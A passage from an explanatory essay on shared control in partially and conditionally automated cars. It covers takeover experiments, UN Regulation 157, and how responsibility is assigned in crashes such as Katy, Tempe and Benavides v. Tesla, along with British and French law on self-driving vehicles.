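Sharing control increased the minimum time to collision in both ordinary and urgent events, even though drivers generally braked later, perhaps because they expected the car to help. In the ordinary event, drivers' results also varied less with shared control. In the urgent event, two other measures of exposure to danger varied more between drivers than after a full handover, and several drivers crashed while sharing control.

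Zhou and colleagues compared how each driver handled the urgent event with shared control and after a full handover. Sharing control improved the smallest time to collision by more than 0.2 seconds for 26 of the 32 drivers and made little difference for five. The remaining driver did clearly worse. He braked sooner than he had after a full handover, but not effectively, and reported a much higher workload. The researchers conclude that mental overload explains the poor results and that training could help, but this is a guess because only one driver was in the worst group.

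The equal split is another possible explanation, because it halves the driver's braking whenever the software isn't also braking. A driver who doesn't expect this may well feel overloaded.

Van Dintel tested haptic guidance through the steering wheel. Thirty people took over at 100 km/h, with either five or seven seconds to do so. They held a steadier course with the guidance than after an abrupt handover, but they also passed closer to obstacles. The guidance limited sharp evasive steering, and driver and car pushed against each other more in the urgent takeovers. The guidance was programmed to change lanes in four seconds. A driver who needed two seconds to respond to a five-second request would have had only three left, so he would have had to steer faster than the guidance did.

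Both experiments suggest that continued help from the car suits handovers in which the driver has time and the car's plan is sound. In an emergency, the car should add to the driver's braking or steering without weakening it.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 normally gives the driver of a Level 3 car at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take back control before the car begins to stop itself. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

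If the driver of a car travelling at 110 km/h doesn't respond, the car continues for those ten seconds, then brakes gently and stops about 18 seconds and 420 metres after the request. Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took 25.7 seconds, by which time the car would have been stationary for about eight seconds. However, a real car's warnings become more insistent and would probably have prompted a faster response.

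Ten seconds is well over most measured takeover times, and close to the 8.65 seconds that Liang and colleagues' averages imply for takeover time and buffer combined. But the car may not be able to drive safely for the full ten seconds. If it detects missing lane markings 100 metres ahead, it reaches them in a little over three seconds and has to handle the situation itself until the driver takes over.

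The UNECE regulation is also meant to shorten the first stages of the takeover. When the car issues a request, it requires any built-in display that the driver is using for something else to switch off automatically. A film on the central screen would disappear, which should prompt the driver to look up. The rule does not cover handheld devices such as phones, which are among the things that delay drivers most.

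### The dispute over Level 3

Critics find it contradictory that Level 3 lets drivers stop following the traffic, then relies on them to understand it again within seconds. Evidence on takeovers gives this objection considerable support, since some drivers respond very slowly and some who respond quickly steer or brake badly. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites research by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers braked but did nothing else to prevent a collision. It also cites two studies, one by Butmee and colleagues and one by Pipkorn and colleagues, which found that drivers could hardly steady the car in some cases. Both teams concluded that in such cases the car should stop by itself without asking the driver to take over.

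Defenders of Level 3 can reply that many of these experiments test the wrong thing. In a typical one, the automation stops driving just as an obstacle appears, and the driver has to prevent the crash. A proper Level 3 car keeps driving after it requests a takeover. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026) describes such a system as performing the driving task "instead of the driver". On this view, a driver who misses the request is delayed but not hurt. Level 3 also compares well with partial automation, which may give the driver no warning at all, as happened in San Antonio.

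The reply is convincing for events the car can predict, such as a motorway exit or the end of its operating domain. It is weaker when the car detects its limits late, as with the two test cars that gave half a second's warning. The last resort is also not always safe, because the car may stop in a live lane.

A car that can always drive safely until its driver is ready, and can always stop safely if the driver never is, doesn't need the driver for safety and is in effect a Level 4 car. A Level 3 car cannot do both in some situations, and these tend to leave the driver the least time to take over.

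Carmakers can more easily give drivers enough time to take over by detecting hazards earlier than by getting drivers to respond faster. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors or radio warnings between vehicles over new kinds of takeover request. At 110 km/h, detecting a hazard 100 metres further away gives the driver an extra 3.3 seconds. The most effective change to the takeover request that Zhang and colleagues found, replacing a visual signal with a sound, saves 1.4 seconds.

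## Who is responsible when shared control fails

If a car warns its driver half a second before it leaves the lane, the driver has almost no chance to prevent the crash but may still take the blame for it. "Control" has three senses here:

- Causing: something a person does, such as pressing a pedal, makes the car move as it does.
- Being able to intervene: a person could change what the car is about to do, in time to matter.
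- Answering: others may fairly demand an explanation, compensation or punishment from that person.

The driver of an ordinary car usually has control in three senses: they cause the car's movements, can change them, and are answerable for them. In a partially automated car, the software causes most of the movements and the driver can change them only by watching closely, but the owner's manual still makes the driver answerable. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that some claims for damages require only fairly simple causal control, while a criminal conviction usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

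### The driver as a horse trainer

Fridman writes that responsibility for control "remains with the driver", even when the software does much of the steering and braking. He compares the driver to the trainer of a horse, who is "in part responsible" for how the horse behaves when ridden. The comparison comes from his principle of deep personalisation. His prototype learns from its driver how to choose between possible paths, so if it learns to follow too closely, it is somewhat fair to blame the driver who taught it.

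The comparison fits the cars on sale much less well. The owner of a Ford Mach-E did not teach it to ignore stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph, and cannot train it not to. The manufacturer did nearly all the training. Fridman is also more cautious than the comparison suggests, since "in part" leaves some of the responsibility with somebody else, and he calls the idea "not a legal framework" but a way of creating an experience.

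### A driver who overrides the car

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went straight on at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, where drivers have to turn right. It hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The speed limit was 30 mph. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026). NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but adds that he overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

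This looks like the easiest case for Fridman's rule, because the driver caused the speed and could have lifted his foot off the accelerator. Covering Katy reported that prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July.

However, he also told police that he had passed out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. The car recorded how far the pedal went down, but not whether he was conscious. If he was unconscious, he caused the speed but could not change it, and his responsibility would depend on whether he had reason, when he set off, to expect that he might pass out. His phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which may point to impatience rather than illness. According to The Next Web's summary, the NTSB found that the driver caused the crash, but the agency has published only preliminary findings and has not determined a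 probable cause.

Transport Topics reports that Tesla is facing a lawsuit. Even if the driver pressed the accelerator deliberately, there would still be a question of whether Tesla's system should have blocked the command. Carmakers have good reason to let the accelerator override the software, because a driver may need to get out of danger quickly. But a backup system like Toyota's Guardian is meant to block a command that would cause a crash.

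### A driver who fails to intervene

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Video showed the safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, looking down until just before the impact. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that he might seek charges against the safety driver. Investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Uber's system disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

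In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses this crash to illustrate how blame falls on the nearest person. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the people inside.

Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much of it. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, and the tank they used as a guide remained misleadingly full. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the blame they received was out of proportion to the control they had.

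The same distinction applies to the Tempe crash. The safety driver was paid to watch the road, and could probably have intervened if she had been watching. Blaming her may be fair, but it does not explain why Uber disabled the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on one person to notice every hazard.

Elish supports her argument with a few accidents and their press coverage, so she cannot show how often blame is misplaced. She also limits the argument to perceptions of blame, particularly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, for which the manufacturer took the blame. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and months of inquiry had passed before the press reported it. Car crashes, by contrast, tend to be sudden and public, and there is usually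 a person in the driver's seat who seems to have had a chance to act.

Investigators can resist the tendency to blame the nearest person, as the NTSB did when it listed the car's failure to detect a stopped vehicle among the causes of the BlueCruise crash in San Antonio. The nearest person may also be outside the car. The remote agent who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin would have been an obvious target for blame if a child had been hurt.

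### A driver who is asked too late

Elish describes how, under aviation certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can be found at fault, even if the handover was badly designed.

A car can create the same problem by giving the driver less time to take over than she needs. In a Level 3 car, a driver reading on her phone is doing what the system allows. If it gives her two seconds to deal with roadworks and she needs five, she did not cause the danger and could not have prevented it. The engineers who set the car's warning time had more control over the outcome than she did. A Level 2 driver in the same position is partly to blame, because she should have been watching, but even an attentive driver needs some time to understand that the car will not handle the roadworks.

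Fridman could reply that his design would never leave a driver so far out of the loop. That would defend the design, but it would not be a reason to hold drivers responsible when a car does leave them that far out of the loop.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a way to decide whether anyone is really in control. They take the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it expresses the demand that people, not algorithms, should keep control of decisions to kill. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, since a person may be there only to press a button when a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

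The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that it would have behaved differently if those had been different. They illustrate this with image-recognition software that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, and so would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A car that slows down for moving traffic but not for a stationary car fails in a similar way, because it seems to be avoiding collisions only until the car ahead has stopped.

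The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. In their military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets both requirements. Partial automation can produce the same gap if engineers know that the car will not brake for a stopped vehicle but expect the driver to handle it, while the driver accepts responsibility but believes that the car will brake.

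On this account, the person in control can be outside the car. A driverless taxi could be under meaningful human control if the company's staff understood its limits and accepted responsibility for them, while a car with a driver's hands on the wheel might not be. Road design can also contribute to control, so a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might qualify if it had its own lane.

The theory doesn't settle whose reasons are relevant or how reliably a car has to respond to them, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge. It also gives a jury no method for dividing damages. It is more useful to designers, who can use it to look for the gap before anyone is hurt.

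### Drivers who knew the limits

A driver chooses to switch on partial automation, and the manual explains what it requires. If she agrees to supervise and then watches a film, it seems fair to hold her to the agreement, even if she could no longer prevent the crash by the time she looked up. Moral philosophers reason the same way about drunk drivers, who may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash but are responsible for having chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to pilots, who should check before a flight that their systems will let them do their duty.

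This reply depends on drivers having been told the limits clearly. In December 2025, a US appeals court accepted that Tesla had represented its technology as needing a "fully attentive driver", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025). But the case was about whether Tesla had misled investors, not what drivers understood. Buyers had also seen a 2016 Tesla video stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

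The reply is convincing when a driver deliberately looks away, but much less so when a driver tries to supervise and fails. In Volvo's experiments, some drivers crashed into objects they were looking at despite explicit instructions, so a driver's agreement to supervise is not enough to make them capable of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore want psychological evidence on whether the demands placed on drivers are reasonable, and add that designers must let users check what a system can do. The reply also does not address people who never agreed to anything, such as the woman in the house in Katy.

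### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury weighed most of these arguments in August 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

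McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding the cruise control set to 45 mph. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians. CleanTechnica (2025) reported that McGee said the car gave him no warning. Tesla's instructions told drivers not to use Autopilot on roads like this one, but the car let him switch it on there.

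His record with the system supported both sides. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that Autopilot had locked him out 23 times in three months for ignoring its warnings, including once on the drive that ended in the crash. He almost certainly knew he was supposed to pay attention. But Tesla's system had also recorded his inattention each time, and he could turn it back on by shifting into park and back into drive. An expert for the plaintiffs thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative, with some reason, since people also reach for dropped phones in ordinary cars.

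The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee, who had settled separately, was not a defendant at the trial and does not pay the other 67% under the verdict (The Express Tribune, 2025).

Tesla maintains that McGee was "solely at fault" (Straight Arrow News, *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*). In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla.

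In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups list three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They argue that none was standard in 2019, and that a driver who is steering and accelerating does not expect the car to take back control. This is a good argument against requiring the braking, which could also have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there. It is weaker against the other two features, which could have stopped McGee from relying on Autopilot before he reached the junction. Those two features were also feasible. Fridman's 2018 paper mentions that General Motors' Super Cruise already had a camera to track the driver's head.

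The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would be about $128 million. The business groups say the current punitive award is almost five times the compensatory damages, but they count only Tesla's share, and the award is about one and a half times the victims' full losses.

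A Florida Senate bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver assistance systems stalled in committee in March 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

One jury's percentages do not bind the next jury, and the appeal court may set them aside. But the verdict shows that a manufacturer in the United States can be held partly responsible even when the driver overrode the system, ignored the road and bore most of the blame. Tesla may therefore have to defend its design over the crash in Katy, whatever happens to the driver.

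### Britain and France

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible, instead of leaving it to a jury. It applies only to cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. While the self-driving feature is on, a person who is in a position to take control, but is not controlling the car, is a "user-in-charge". Users-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives, but they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. A company, usually the manufacturer, has to answer to the regulator for how the car behaves. Under a 2018 Act, the car's insurer compensates victims first and can then reclaim the money from whoever was at fault.

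The 2024 Act is not yet fully in force. In 2025, the government set a target of the second half of 2027.

France has already changed its criminal law for Level 3 cars. Since September 2022, its highway code has protected drivers from prosecution for what the car does while an approved system is driving and they are using it as intended. If the car kills or injures someone during that time, prosecutors can charge the manufacturer, but they have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault.

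Neither country has a legal category for Fridman's car, which the driver and software control together. Either the car is driving itself under an approved system, or the person is the driver and is responsible for it, even if software does nearly all the steering.

Both laws also return responsibility to the person if the period for taking over ends without a response. That is fair only if the period is long enough for slow drivers as well as average ones. The British Act addresses this by directing ministers to require that the person has enough time to prepare and that the car can deal safely with someone who never responds.
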